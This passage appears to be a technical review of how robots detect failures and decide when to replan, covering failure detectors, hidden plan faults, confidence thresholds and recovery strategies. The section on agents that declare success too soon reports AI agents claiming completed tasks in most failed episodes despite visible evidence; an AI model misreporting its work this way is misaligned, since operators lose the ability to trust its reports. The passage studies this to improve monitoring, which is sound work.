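Given the same recordings and prompt, GPT-4.1 would have interrupted nearly half of the successful pick-ups, while Gemini would have missed more than half of the failed ones. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a monitor's main error from false alarms to missed failures. The missed failures included attempts that were almost complete and some in which the robot handled the wrong object, such as a can of Coca-Cola instead of Pepsi. The models in FailBench mostly detected visible differences of this kind.

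### Guardian's training on generated failures

If general models misread robot scenes, training them on robot failures seems an obvious remedy. The difficulty is finding enough failures, since most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, generated failures from successes automatically:

- In simulation, they changed one step of a successful run so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong object or left the right one in the wrong place.
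- For real recordings, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot moving a spoon might come with an instruction to move a fork. Or they replaced the final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened.
- For plans, they swapped, removed or contradicted steps, or changed an object or its destination.

This produced more than 36,000 examples, split equally between successes and failures. A larger model, given the correct answers, wrote a short explanation for each example. The team then fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model, on the examples. The resulting model, Guardian, compares images from before and after a step, writes out its reasoning and decides whether the step succeeded. It can also check a plan before the robot moves.

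Guardian correctly judged 77–86% of steps in three sets of real recordings that were not in its training data, compared with 77–80% for GPT-4o. Across four datasets with labeled failure types, it accepted 91% of successful steps and detected 76% of failed ones. It detected 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes but only 61% of cases where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Most of these test examples came from the same generator as the training data, which probably inflates the results.

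Guardian's errors usually came from perception. A person reviewed its reasoning on 300 examples from the three real sets. In 68–93% of the errors, depending on the set, the first mistake was in the description of the images rather than in the conclusion drawn from it.

### Why Guardian does worse in FailBench

Guardian averaged only 0.63 in FailBench, but FailBench and Pacaud and colleagues report similar accuracy on the two sources they share. On steps performed by a real UR5 arm, Pacaud and colleagues report 0.77 and FailBench reports 0.74. On altered recordings from BridgeData V2, a large collection of household demonstrations, both report 0.85. The low average comes from the other 11 sources, where Guardian scored 0.60 and InternVL3-8B, the model it started from, scored 0.64.

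The input format may explain part of this. Guardian learned from images taken before and after a single step. In FailBench, only the UR5 and BridgeData recordings come as start and end images. The rest are videos, and many show whole tasks. Those two sets also come from Guardian's developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from the effect of unfamiliar robots and failures.

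Models trained on generated failures can also learn shortcuts. If the final image is a copy of the first, a model can detect the failure by comparing the two images, without learning anything about mugs or grippers. Guardian detected 96% of failures with no progress, but a real failed grasp usually moves something.

Chen found the same pattern with a detector fine-tuned on about 52,600 recorded attempts. Both models in the table saw the same images:

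| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A robot model included in training, 268 attempts | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Two tasks withheld from training, same robot, 80 of those attempts | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Other laboratories and robots, 459 attempts | 79.4% | 78.2% |

The improvement from fine-tuning shrinks to about one percentage point on the withheld tasks and disappears in other laboratories. Fine-tuning therefore looks worthwhile for a factory arm that repeats a few known tasks, if the developer can collect real failures. For a household robot, a strong general model seems safer, and any fine-tuned detector needs testing on robots and tasks that its developers didn't choose.

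### When a weak checker makes things worse

Pacaud and colleagues also tested Guardian as a live checker. It examined the plan and then each completed step. When it found a failure, the robot retried or the planner wrote a new plan using Guardian's explanation. Over ten simulated tasks with 100 runs each, the success rate rose from 0.45 without a checker to 0.54 with Guardian. With the original InternVL3-8B as the checker, it was 0.49. So nearly half of the improvement came from having any checker and the chance to retry, and the rest came from training and written reasoning. The reasoning raises the time per check from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds.

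On a real arm, they ran three tasks under normal conditions and with people moving or swapping objects. These are the totals for the three tasks:

| Checker | Successes, normal runs | Successes, disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained checker made normal runs less successful, apparently because it couldn't reliably tell success from failure and interrupted steps that had worked. The difference was six runs, which could be chance, but the success rate fell in all three tasks. When people interfered, the same checker nearly tripled the number of successes.

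Whether a weak checker is useful therefore depends on how often something goes wrong. The checker lowered performance by 10 percentage points in normal runs and raised it by about 27 in disturbed ones, so it would help overall only if disturbances affected more than about 27% of runs. A test in which people disturb every run would make such a checker look excellent, because it would leave out the losses in normal runs.

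### Agents that declare success too soon

A planner can also check its own work. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two recent agents do this: Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Both control robot arms by calling tools or writing short programs. The agents attempted 30 simulated tasks, such as arranging dominoes or inserting a graphics card, through 13 control interfaces. The agent had to decide when it was done, because reaching the goal didn't end an episode. A separate program determined whether the agent was right.

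Each agent ran 390 episodes. Claude Code ended 96 of its 117 failed episodes (82.1%) by claiming success, and Codex ended 78 of its 110 (70.9%) that way. An operator who relied on these claims would learn of fewer than a third of the failures.

The agents often had the evidence they needed to tell that they had failed. In a fresh conversation, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the instruction and the last images the agent had received before claiming success. This judge rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, while accepting 95.4% and 98.7% of their true ones. In one episode, Codex reported that a domino had fallen over but still declared the task complete. The judge detected the gap in the row and rejected the claim.

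Since Codex and the judge used the same model, poor visual perception can't explain most of Codex's false claims. Codex may have relied too heavily on its own plan and the commands it had issued. The difference may also arise because the judge had to answer a direct question about the outcome, while Codex only had to end the episode. Bai and colleagues didn't ask Codex that question in its original conversation, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Codex also made most of its false claims without looking at the scene again.

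This is a good reason to give the final check to a separate model call that doesn't see the planner's account of what it did. If the judge's rates held for all of Codex's claims, of which 21.8% were false, about 5% of the claims the judge accepted would still be false. The real figure would probably be higher, because Bai and colleagues left out seven tasks, including six where the final images hardly show the outcome and the judge rejected many true successes. They also ran the judge only after the episodes had ended, so it's unclear how many failures an agent could have repaired after a rejection.

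Checking individual actions was much less effective. When the system reported failed grasps and placements to Claude Code, the share of failed episodes that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. With 60 episodes per condition, that is a difference of one episode. Adding automatic retries didn't raise task success, and only 2 of 32 corrections fixed a failed grasp.

### Acting only on confident answers

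Another remedy is to ignore the model's answer when it is too uncertain. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2024 with KnowLoop, the system that refers overly uncertain checks to a person, by setting a threshold on the entropy of the model's yes-or-no answer. Prompting the model for a confidence score was less useful, partly because it often failed to give a number.

The model was LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. The table shows results from a real robot arm with and without the option to ask. The accuracy figures cover only the checks the model decided itself.

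| Task | Success, LLaVA alone | Success, KnowLoop | Accuracy, LLaVA alone | Accuracy, KnowLoop | Checks referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a notebook | 30% | 70% | 58% | 78% | 28% |
| Put a phone in a drawer | 50% | 80% | 58% | 81% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 70% | 26% | 76% | 22% |

In the sponge task, 100 checks with KnowLoop would produce 28 questions and about 16 wrong verdicts, compared with 42 wrong verdicts from LLaVA alone. A stricter threshold would reduce the errors further but lead to more questions. Even without a stricter threshold, a robot that checked each of the four steps in the coffee plan would ask roughly one question per cup.

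Filtering can't account for all of the improvement. If LLaVA is right in 26 of 100 checks and a person handles 22 of the wrong ones, LLaVA is right in only 26 of the remaining 78, or 33%. KnowLoop reached 76% in the drawer task. The two conditions were separate runs, so the situations checked probably differed, and a few easier cases could have made a large difference.

The remedy also requires a model that is less confident when it's wrong, which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly weren't. Saurabh and colleagues found that, despite the error rates above, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of about 98–99%, and Gemini gave its own above 99.9%. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the size of their mistakes. A threshold on such probabilities would either let nearly every error through or depend on tiny differences between numbers close to 1. *The Yes-Man Syndrome*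 (2026) describes a similar problem in GPT-5.4 as a planner, which often treated an object it couldn't identify with certainty as visually confirmed and based its plan on it.

Training can make the probabilities more accurate, but only for familiar conditions. On the robot model used in its training, Chen's detector gave probabilities that differed from actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. In other laboratories, the difference was 15 points, and the detector tended to underestimate success. A confidence threshold set in one kitchen may therefore not suit another, as with the calibrated alarm thresholds discussed earlier.

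Sometimes a person can't judge the outcome from a video either. Chen had someone label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. Sending such a case to a remote operator who sees the same video won't settle it, but a second look from another angle might.

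## Faults that produce no mismatch

A monitor can read every image correctly and still miss a fault, because the expected state may be wrong. Suppose a plan for fried eggs has steps to turn on the stove, cook the eggs and serve them, but none to turn the stove off. "Stove on" enters the expected state when the robot turns the knob, and no later step removes it. At the end, the camera shows the stove on, which matches the expected state, so the monitor raises no alarm, though it would if someone turned the stove off.

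The plan itself is wrong in these cases, as it was for the robot that turned on the wrong burner, so better sensors wouldn't help. Checking the goal as well helps only if the goal is complete. For example, "eggs cooked and served" is true even if the stove is still on. The missing information has to come from outside the plan.

### A simulated kitchen that tracks contamination

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, measured how often language models write plans with hidden failures, in which an action works as intended but leaves the result spoiled or dangerous. Six models planned 100 cooking tasks, which involved about 27 actions each on average. A simulator then ran each plan in two phases:

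1. Before each action, check its preconditions and record any violation as a visible failure. Then update the state of the world.
2. After the last action, inspect the final state. Record a hidden failure for any food that is contaminated, unwashed or unsafe to eat raw, and for any appliance that is still on.

The inspection works because the simulator tracks more of the world than the preconditions require. When raw chicken touches a cutting board, the simulator marks the board as contaminated. If lettuce then touches the board, the simulator marks the lettuce too, and serving it uncooked counts as a failure. A precondition check would miss this, because slicing lettuce doesn't require a clean board.

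The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote error-free plans for only 17 of the 100 tasks. The share of plans with hidden failures ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 56% for GPT-5.4. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. However, the inspection finds only the kinds of harm that someone programmed it to look for. Lu and colleagues mention forgotten baking powder as an example of a hidden failure, but their published procedure doesn't check for it, so some plans counted as error-free may contain hidden failures.

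Feedback during execution made hidden failures more common. When GPT-5.4 used Inner Monologue, with the simulator reporting the state after each step, visible failures fell from 1.75 to 0.28 per plan, but hidden ones rose from 1.11 to 1.91. With ReAct, there were 0.06 visible failures and 1.98 hidden ones per plan. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback doesn't reveal hidden failures, and that the extra actions needed to recover from visible ones create more opportunities for hidden harm. About as many plans were free of errors with feedback (10–15%) as without it (13%).

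### Looking for hazards before each action

Lu and colleagues also tested a "foresight" prompt, which makes the model reason about the state before it commits to each action. The model works out what the robot is holding and which appliances are on, checks the action's preconditions, predicts its effects and looks for hazards. If it finds a problem, it revises the action. They compared this prompt with Self-Refine, an existing method in which the model writes the whole plan and then reviews it against a checklist.

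| Model | Prompt | Plans with hidden failures | Hidden failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 56% | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | Review afterwards | 14% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Foresight | 17% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 29% | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Review afterwards | 16% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Foresight | 20% | 0.30 |

The foresight prompt cut the number of hidden failures per plan by up to 72%, with the largest drop in Claude Opus 4.6. The share of that model's plans with at least one hidden failure fell by less than a third. For these two models, reviewing the finished plan worked about as well as foresight against hidden failures, and foresight was clearly better only against visible ones. The foresight runs also used more reasoning effort than the plain ones, which may account for part of the improvement.

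Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Keeping track of the state left hidden failures at 1.13 per plan, checking for hazards cut them to 0.55, and the full prompt cut them to 0.34. So most of the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. The prompt names some of the hazards that the final inspection checks for, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables, and it might be much less effective against hazards it doesn't mention.

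### HelpMeOut and the check at the end

*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch people instead of robots. The episodes are simulated household tasks with errors modeled on those of people with dementia or brain injuries, such as skipping a step or stirring coffee with a fork. Two of the monitors replay the person's actions in a symbolic simulator, as a plan monitor could replay a robot's.

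At each step $t$, a monitor gives a probability $p_t$ that an error is occurring. An episode's score is the highest of these probabilities, leaving out the first quarter of the episode:

$$s = \max_t p_t$$

The benchmark's main metric is the ROC-AUC of $s$, which is how often a faulty episode has a higher $s$ than a correct one. This metric doesn't depend on when the alarm comes. The test set had 312 faulty and 188 correct episodes.

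| Monitor | Main score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 |
| Precondition check | 0.513 |
| Replanning monitor | 0.887 |
| Replanning monitor, end-of-task check only | 0.802 |
| Replanning monitor, without the end-of-task check | 0.669 |

The precondition check raised no false alarms and caught about 8 of the 312 faulty episodes. That count comes from its main score of 0.513, since a yes-or-no check with no false alarms scores 0.5 plus half its recall. The benchmark's design largely guarantees this result. Wang and colleagues included only errors that a person could physically carry out, and seven of the nine error types had to satisfy every precondition. The score therefore doesn't show how many errors a precondition check would catch in a real kitchen.

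The replanning monitor also knows the goal in general terms, for instance that some bread should end up toasted, buttered and on a plate. It makes a plan, follows the person's progress through it and makes a new one when they depart from it. If the departure adds $\Delta$ steps to the work remaining, then

$$p_t = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 1}$$

When the person declares the task finished, the monitor sets $p_t$ to 1 if the goal isn't met.

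One extra step gives a probability of 0.5, which is the alarm threshold. People often take a roundabout route, so the monitor raised false alarms in 62% of correct episodes. Even a version given the exact final state raised false alarms in 33%.

The check at the end was far more reliable. It scored 0.802 with no false alarms, which by the same arithmetic as before means it caught about 60% of the faulty episodes. The other faulty episodes ended with the goal satisfied, for example when someone put an unrelated item on the plate next to the toast.

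Language models didn't solve the problem of false alarms. On a sample of 60 episodes, four of the larger models, when allowed to reason first, raised an alarm at exactly the right step in 42–50% of the faulty episodes with an error before the end. They also raised alarms in 30–77% of the correct episodes.

### Why omissions appear only at the end

Many household steps can happen in more than one order, so a missing step isn't an error until the person has finished. Someone who has poured a coffee and not stirred it, for example, may still stir it after buttering the toast. HelpMeOut therefore counts an omission as visible only at the end, unless it has an earlier consequence, such as when the person puts an item away before doing what the task requires with it.

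Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, makes the difference precise. In the table, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later point" and $\mathbf{W}$ means "until".

| Rule | Formula | When a violation is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Never spill | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{spill}$ | At the spill |
| No lettuce on the board until the board is clean | $\neg\text{lettuce on board}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{board clean}$ | When lettuce touches the dirty board |
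| A stove that is on must go off later | $\mathbf{G}(\text{stove on} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stove off})$ | When the task ends |

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first two kinds of rule for robot arms, so a monitor can detect every violation at the step where it happens. For the third kind, a designer can add a deadline, such as five minutes after the pan leaves the stove, so that the monitor doesn't have to wait for the end of a long task. But the monitor will then raise a false alarm if the robot is about to use the stove again when the deadline passes.

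If a robot has a complete plan, the omission can be detected before it moves, because the remaining steps are already written down. HelpMeOut's monitors have no such list of the person's next steps. If "stove off" is part of the goal, regression (working backwards from the goal through the plan) returns "false" at the step that turns the stove on, because no later step turns it off. A simulator like SIMMER's can also run the whole plan in advance. But a planner that chooses one skill at a time, as SayCan does, has no complete plan to inspect, so the check has to wait until it chooses "done".

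### Four silent faults and the checks they need

Four classes of fault escape a comparison with the plan, and each needs a different additional check. A planner that writes its own conditions can also omit one, which lets even an ordinary fault through.

| Silent fault | Example | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | The robot slices lettuce on the board it used for raw chicken | Test the plan and each step against rules that don't come from the planner |
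| Omitted step | No step turns off the stove | Compare the final state with a complete goal, first in simulation and again at the end |
| Side effect on an untracked object | The arm knocks over a bottle that the plan doesn't mention | Compare the positions of all objects before and after each step |
| Fact hidden from the sensors | The coffee machine's opaque water tank is empty | Add a sensor, or an action that reveals the fact |

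A check at the end can miss a wrong plan because later steps may hide the harm. In an example from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes away the stains, so the final state looks fine. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used simulated household tasks where the arrangement of objects created a hazard, such as moving an object while something else is still resting on it. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of the tasks, but only 40% without breaking a safety condition along the way or at the end.

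A second model can review the plan before the robot moves. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) gives a separate verifier the plan and the camera image to check for missing prerequisites and steps in an impossible order. Such a verifier can miss the same errors as the planner. Pacaud and colleagues trained a failure detector, Guardian, whose published mistakes include one plan with a missing step and another with the wrong object.

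The hard part of catching omitted steps is writing a complete goal for every task. Each task in *IS-Bench* has its own safety conditions, which take effect when the robot reaches a particular action. In the noodle-cooking task, for example, turning on the stove activates the condition that the robot must turn it off again. A designer could attach this condition to the action itself, so that it also applied when the robot cooked eggs or soup. Someone would still have to think of each condition, but only once per action instead of once per task. Listing the conditions in the planner's prompt also helps. GPT-4o met 91% of the safety conditions its actions triggered when it had the list, compared with 62% when it had only a general reminder to be careful.

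Side effects are common even when the robot completes its task. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, placed 6–15 obstacles in the path of a simulated two-armed robot. They counted a collision if any object outside the task moved more than 1 cm or turned more than about 6°, or if the robot pressed hard on the furniture. The best policy completed 61% of its runs, but only 48% without a collision, so about one success in five involved a collision. The simulator supplied exact positions, but a real robot would need to locate every object to within a centimeter and distinguish a bottle it knocked over from one a person moved.

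Rules about forbidden events can catch some side effects without comparing the whole scene. Peng and colleagues checked such rules at every simulation step and found violations in 6–21% of successful runs. Policies without extra training for the tasks seemed safe in 78–83% of runs, but they often never touched anything. When they did, they broke a rule 30–54% of the time, so safety figures should count only runs in which the robot does something.

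Some hidden facts are easy to check. The robot could lift the water tank's lid or use a level sensor. Contamination is harder to detect because an ordinary camera can't see bacteria. The robot could keep a record of what has touched the cutting board, as SIMMER's simulator does, but the record would be wrong if someone cut raw chicken on the board while the robot was in another room. Washing the board before every salad is probably easier than checking whether it is contaminated.

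## When an alarm should trigger replanning

An alarm may be false, so a robot that replans after every alarm will sometimes replan for nothing. Whether it should act depends on how likely a fault is and what each mistake costs. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of a needless replan and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the extra cost of carrying on despite a real fault. If the probability of a fault is $p$, replanning wastes $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average, and carrying on wastes $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Replanning is therefore cheaper when

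$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

### Working out the threshold

Suppose a needless replan takes 20 seconds, while ignoring a dropped mug wastes 300 seconds because the robot runs the coffee machine without a mug and someone has to clean up. With these invented times, the threshold for replanning is 20/320, or 6.25%. The scene-graph monitor's precision of about 23% is low but well above that threshold. Over 100 alarms, the robot would waste 1,540 seconds on needless replans and save 6,900 seconds by responding to real faults. Ignoring the alarms would be better only if a needless replan took more than about 90 seconds.

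An irreversible fault lowers the threshold. If the fault would ruin the machine, and the owner counts that as two hours lost, the threshold drops to 20/7,220, or 0.28%. Few monitors can estimate such small probabilities, so making the robot confirm every precondition before an irreversible step, as the simulated lunar rover did, is more practical. The rule counts only losses that replanning can still prevent, so once the mug has smashed, $C_{\text{miss}}$ should no longer include its price.

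False alarms can also outweigh the benefit of catching failures early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when it is worth stopping a simulated robot arm and restarting its task. Even an ideal detector that noticed every failure immediately would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in at most 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. Most runs succeeded, and a failed run ended at the time limit anyway, so stopping early saved little. A false alarm discarded a good attempt and added a reset. Using one real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, took more resources per completed task on average than using no monitor. More false alarms would be acceptable for a robot whose missed faults cause damage, such as spilled coffee.

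Missed faults seem to do more harm than false alarms when a planner relies on a success detector. When Hu and colleagues deliberately corrupted their detector's answers, frequent false reports of completion did the most damage, probably because the planner moved on to the next command. False reports of an unfinished step did only moderate harm. But each error was independent, so the next check usually corrected a false "unfinished", whereas a real detector may repeat the same mistake for a long time.

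### If, when and where to replan

*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that become incomplete even though no action has failed. For example, a robot might open a box and find a phone where it was going to put a mug. The paper's system, Robust-TAMP, calls a vision-language model at the start of the task, when a discovery requires a correction, when a validator rejects a proposed plan, and when an action fails.

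After each completed action, or pair of pick and place actions, the system checks every object it can see or remembers. An object leads to a call only if the remaining plan doesn't already deal with it and one of these conditions holds:

- The object belongs to the task, and the robot still has to do something with it.
- The object doesn't belong to the task, but it occupies a place that the plan needs.

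A phone in the mug's place meets the second condition, but a phone elsewhere in the box meets neither. Checking these conditions resembles working backwards from the goal to find the facts a plan needs. The first condition also covers new work, such as a hidden grocery item the robot has to put away.

A call to the model takes about 92 seconds, so while it waits, the robot continues with steps that don't involve the affected objects or places. The model labels each correction as urgent or deferred. Urgent corrections go to the front of the remaining plan, and deferred ones go after a later step or at the end. The other steps keep their order.

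In 140 simulated runs of kitchen and grilling tasks, Robust-TAMP succeeded 92.1% of the time with 3.8 model calls per run. Inner Monologue, the best of four other systems, succeeded 45.0% of the time with 15 calls. Robust-TAMP had an advantage in the grilling tasks because its prompt had three worked examples, while the others had at most two. In the kitchen, where no system had examples, the success rates were 94% and 64%.

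The researchers also changed one decision at a time, using 40 kitchen runs and 30 grilling runs per version:

| Version | Kitchen success | Grilling success | Kitchen time | Grilling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95% | 87% | 457 s | 373 s |
| Replans for every new object | 95% | 77% | 511 s | 408 s |
| Stands still while the model plans | 93% | 67% | 483 s | 375 s |
| Rewrites the whole remaining plan | 75% | 57% | 434 s | 648 s |
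| Always puts corrections first | 90% | 30% | 473 s | 916 s |
| Always puts corrections last | 53% | 30% | 609 s | 410 s |

Replanning for every new object added 54 seconds to the average kitchen run without raising success. Rewriting the whole remaining plan resulted in 23 failures in 70 runs, compared with 6 for the full system. A needless replan therefore takes time and risks spoiling a good plan.

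The simulator supplied the positions of visible objects, so the tests provide little evidence about false discoveries. The planning model was unreliable, and much of the system's success came from checking and correcting its proposals. The model's first judgment of urgency was correct only 59% of the time, and the system's checks on proposed plans caught 179 of the 257 recorded errors.

### Looking again first

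When an alarm is doubtful, it is often worth looking again before replanning. Suppose a second look takes 5 seconds and gives the right answer 90% of the time. As before, an unnecessary replan loses 20 seconds and a missed fault loses 300. If the probability of a fault is 10%, carrying on loses 30 seconds on average, replanning immediately loses 18, and looking first loses about 10. Looking first loses the least time when the probability of a fault is between about 3% and 27%, a range that includes alarms from the monitor with 23% precision.

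Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, built this option into a system called VAP-TAMP. It checks an action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards. For each condition, it does the following:

1. Ask a vision-language model five differently worded yes-or-no questions about the same image, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?"
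2. If the answers agree, ask whether the view is good enough to decide. If it is, accept the majority answer.
3. If the answers conflict or the view is inadequate, ask the model which way to move, such as left or closer. Then move, take a new image and repeat.
4. If a condition turns out to be false, correct the scene graph and make a new plan.

If the arm hides the mug, all five answers can be wrong for the same reason, so the question about the view matters. VAP-TAMP also has to answer true or false when it reaches its viewpoint limit, so a condition still in doubt can trigger a replan or leave a fault undetected.

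On a real mobile robot, VAP-TAMP completed 88 of 100 household tasks, even though something went wrong during 72 of the runs. OK-Robot completed 76% and COWP 69%. The difference from OK-Robot is probably not due to chance, but the second look isn't the only difference between the systems, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the improvement.

One simulation compared checking the world state before each action, after each action, and at both times. Success averaged 66.5% with both checks, 53.0% with only the check after and 41.5% with only the check before. Checking afterwards probably mattered more because the researchers made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and a check before the action couldn't detect those failures.

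### Replanning before or after a failure

Waiting for an action to fail avoids some needless replanning, but it wastes the failed action and may cause damage. *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) replans without waiting for a failure. It tracks objects more than 20 times a second. If an object appears or disappears, or the user changes the goal, the robot stops and a vision-language model writes a new plan. The monitor compares the current scene with the previous one, so it doesn't check whether the old plan still works.

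The task was to sort objects into two baskets. In one scenario, someone puts a baseball in the correct basket while the robot is working. The old plan would still succeed, because only a mustard bottle remains on the table, but the system replans anyway. In ten trials per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working plan every time, GPT-4o eight times, and Claude Opus 4 never. These are old models, but the result shows that a needless replan can replace a good plan with a bad one.

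Early replanning is useful when someone puts the baseball in the wrong basket, because the old plan would leave it there. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that a robot that waits for a failure before replanning may collide with a new object or reach for an object that is no longer there. They do not measure how much time early replanning saves. In the household tests by Yu and colleagues, checking before each step was faster than replanning after a step failed, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

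Checking whether a change affects the remaining plan, as Robust-TAMP does, avoids most of the needless replanning while keeping the early warning. Some checks can happen before the robot starts. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list the assumptions behind an instruction, such as that a cup contains cold water, and test them against sensor data. They tried this on only ten cases.

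### Retry, repair, rewrite or ask

The right response depends on how much of the plan still works:

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the skill | The mug slipped but is still within reach | The same attempt keeps failing |
| Repair part of the plan | A cup is in the coffee machine | The correction goes in the wrong place |
| Write a new plan | The machine is broken, but there is a kettle | The new plan undoes finished work |
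| Ask a person | The machine's door is jammed | The robot waits, or nobody answers |

*Recover* (Cornelio and Diab, 2024) describes an early system that used written rules to match each type of failure with advice for the planner. If a cup breaks, for example, the advice may be to fetch another, while a dropped plastic cup only needs picking up. GPT-4 then used this advice, the goal, the old plan and a description of the scene to write a new plan.

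The rules detected every failure in 90 combinations of simulated task and failure, but the simulator supplied the correct objects, states and sounds, so perception errors had almost no effect. The robot recovered from about 70% of the failures, but completed only 59% of the easier tasks and 33% of the longer ones. GPT-4 often planned for two arms even when told in the prompt that the robot had one. On easier tasks where Recover had succeeded, a system using only the language model replanned correctly in 18% of cases. Written advice seems to have helped considerably but didn't make the new plans reliable.

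*DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagnosis to choose among several levels of recovery. To test a grasp, the system checks how far the gripper is open and whether the object moves with it. It treats missing measurements as unknown. If the object has only shifted, the robot can replay its recorded grasp at the new position. Otherwise, it can use a prepared skill, such as choosing a new grasp from the object's shape. A language model writes corrective code only after the original program has ended or repeatedly failed.

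These are the results for 801 simulated runs with scheduled disturbances, such as a slipped grasp or a moved container:

| System | Success | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 58.7% | 4.7 s |
| With replayed motions and prepared skills | 77.7% | 5.5 s |
| With the language model as well | 81.9% | 19.6 s |

The local methods took about 1.8 seconds in total when the robot used them, and the language model took 63 seconds when it was used. The version with the language model stage had 34 more successes, and the stage took roughly five and a half minutes for each one. That version also had 400 extra movement steps available, so the model may not account for all 34. Trying the quick local methods first still looks sensible because they provided most of the improvement.

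The system's diagnoses were often wrong. Yi and colleagues could independently establish the first fault in 161 runs. The system responded in 126 of them but named the right fault and object in only 57. Responding to new measurements evidently helped even when the formal diagnosis was wrong.

No single response to an alarm works at every point in a run. In one setting that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which simply continuing was likely to succeed. Adding a scripted recovery raised this to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have helped little without a different response, such as starting again.

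Asking a person for help makes sense when the robot lacks the information or physical ability to continue. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier system, KnowNo, that uses conformal prediction to narrow down the possible next actions. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person if several do.

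A robot stopped by a jammed door needs physical help rather than advice. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a method that updates the language model's plan with the result of that help. Without this update, if a person put the mug in the machine, the robot's plan would still list it as on the counter, creating a new mismatch.

### When replanning causes the failure

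Replanning after a false alarm can cause the fault that the alarm reported. Suppose a robot is holding a mug over the floor when the monitor wrongly reports an empty gripper. The new plan begins with pick(mug), so the gripper opens to prepare for the grasp and the mug falls. Chen and colleagues argue that a false alarm mainly leads to an emergency stop and some extra planning time, with little effect on whether the task succeeds. Their argument doesn't hold for the mug, though it is plausible for a parcel on a factory table.

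Recovery can also disrupt a program that would have succeeded without it. When Yi and colleagues moved the destination by 12 cm, local recovery raised success from 49 to 77 of 90 runs. When they moved it by only 6 cm, recovery lowered success from 79 to 67. They left the 6 cm runs out of their main results, although including them would barely change the overall rates. A monitor should therefore tolerate errors that a skill can already handle.

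New plans can also undo finished work. In *LERa*, Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues (2025) found that after a block was dropped, a vision-language model's new plan sometimes also moved blocks that were already in the right place. In their simulated household tasks set in unfamiliar rooms, success with replanning fell from 46.8% to 20.5% as the checker's error rate rose from about 2.5% to 15%. Replanning still helped at the higher error rate, since success without it was only 13.0%. Success without replanning had also fallen, from 31.7%, so needless plans can't explain the whole decline.

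Replanning can become a loop if it doesn't remove the cause of the alarm. If the robot's arm still blocks the camera after the robot makes a new plan, the monitor will raise the same alarm. Liu, You and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* that slow planning can make this worse. Each call to the planner includes a growing history of the task, so later calls take longer, and the delay can trigger more replanning. In one simulated navigation test, every run succeeded, but 85.5% of planning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline.

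The BRACE controller allows another replanning call only after a minimum number of steps since both the last call and the last change of plan. Repeated failures can override these limits. BRACE also shortens the history, which cut missed deadlines in the navigation test to 4.7%. In a harder test with robot arms, BRACE succeeded 80% of the time, while uncontrolled replanning failed. BRACE used both the waiting periods and the shorter history in that test, so the result doesn't show how much the waiting periods helped.

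Waiting periods also have a drawback, since the mug may really slip just after a new plan begins. An alarm about immediate danger should still stop the robot, even if the planner has to wait. For other faults, it helps to limit repetition instead. *RegenHarness* (2026) assigns each type of failure an ordered list of responses and can forbid the robot from repeating a failed action without new evidence. If the robot can't find an object, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint. *Cybo-Waiter* retries a subtask up to a fixed limit, then requests a new plan that keeps the finished subtasks.

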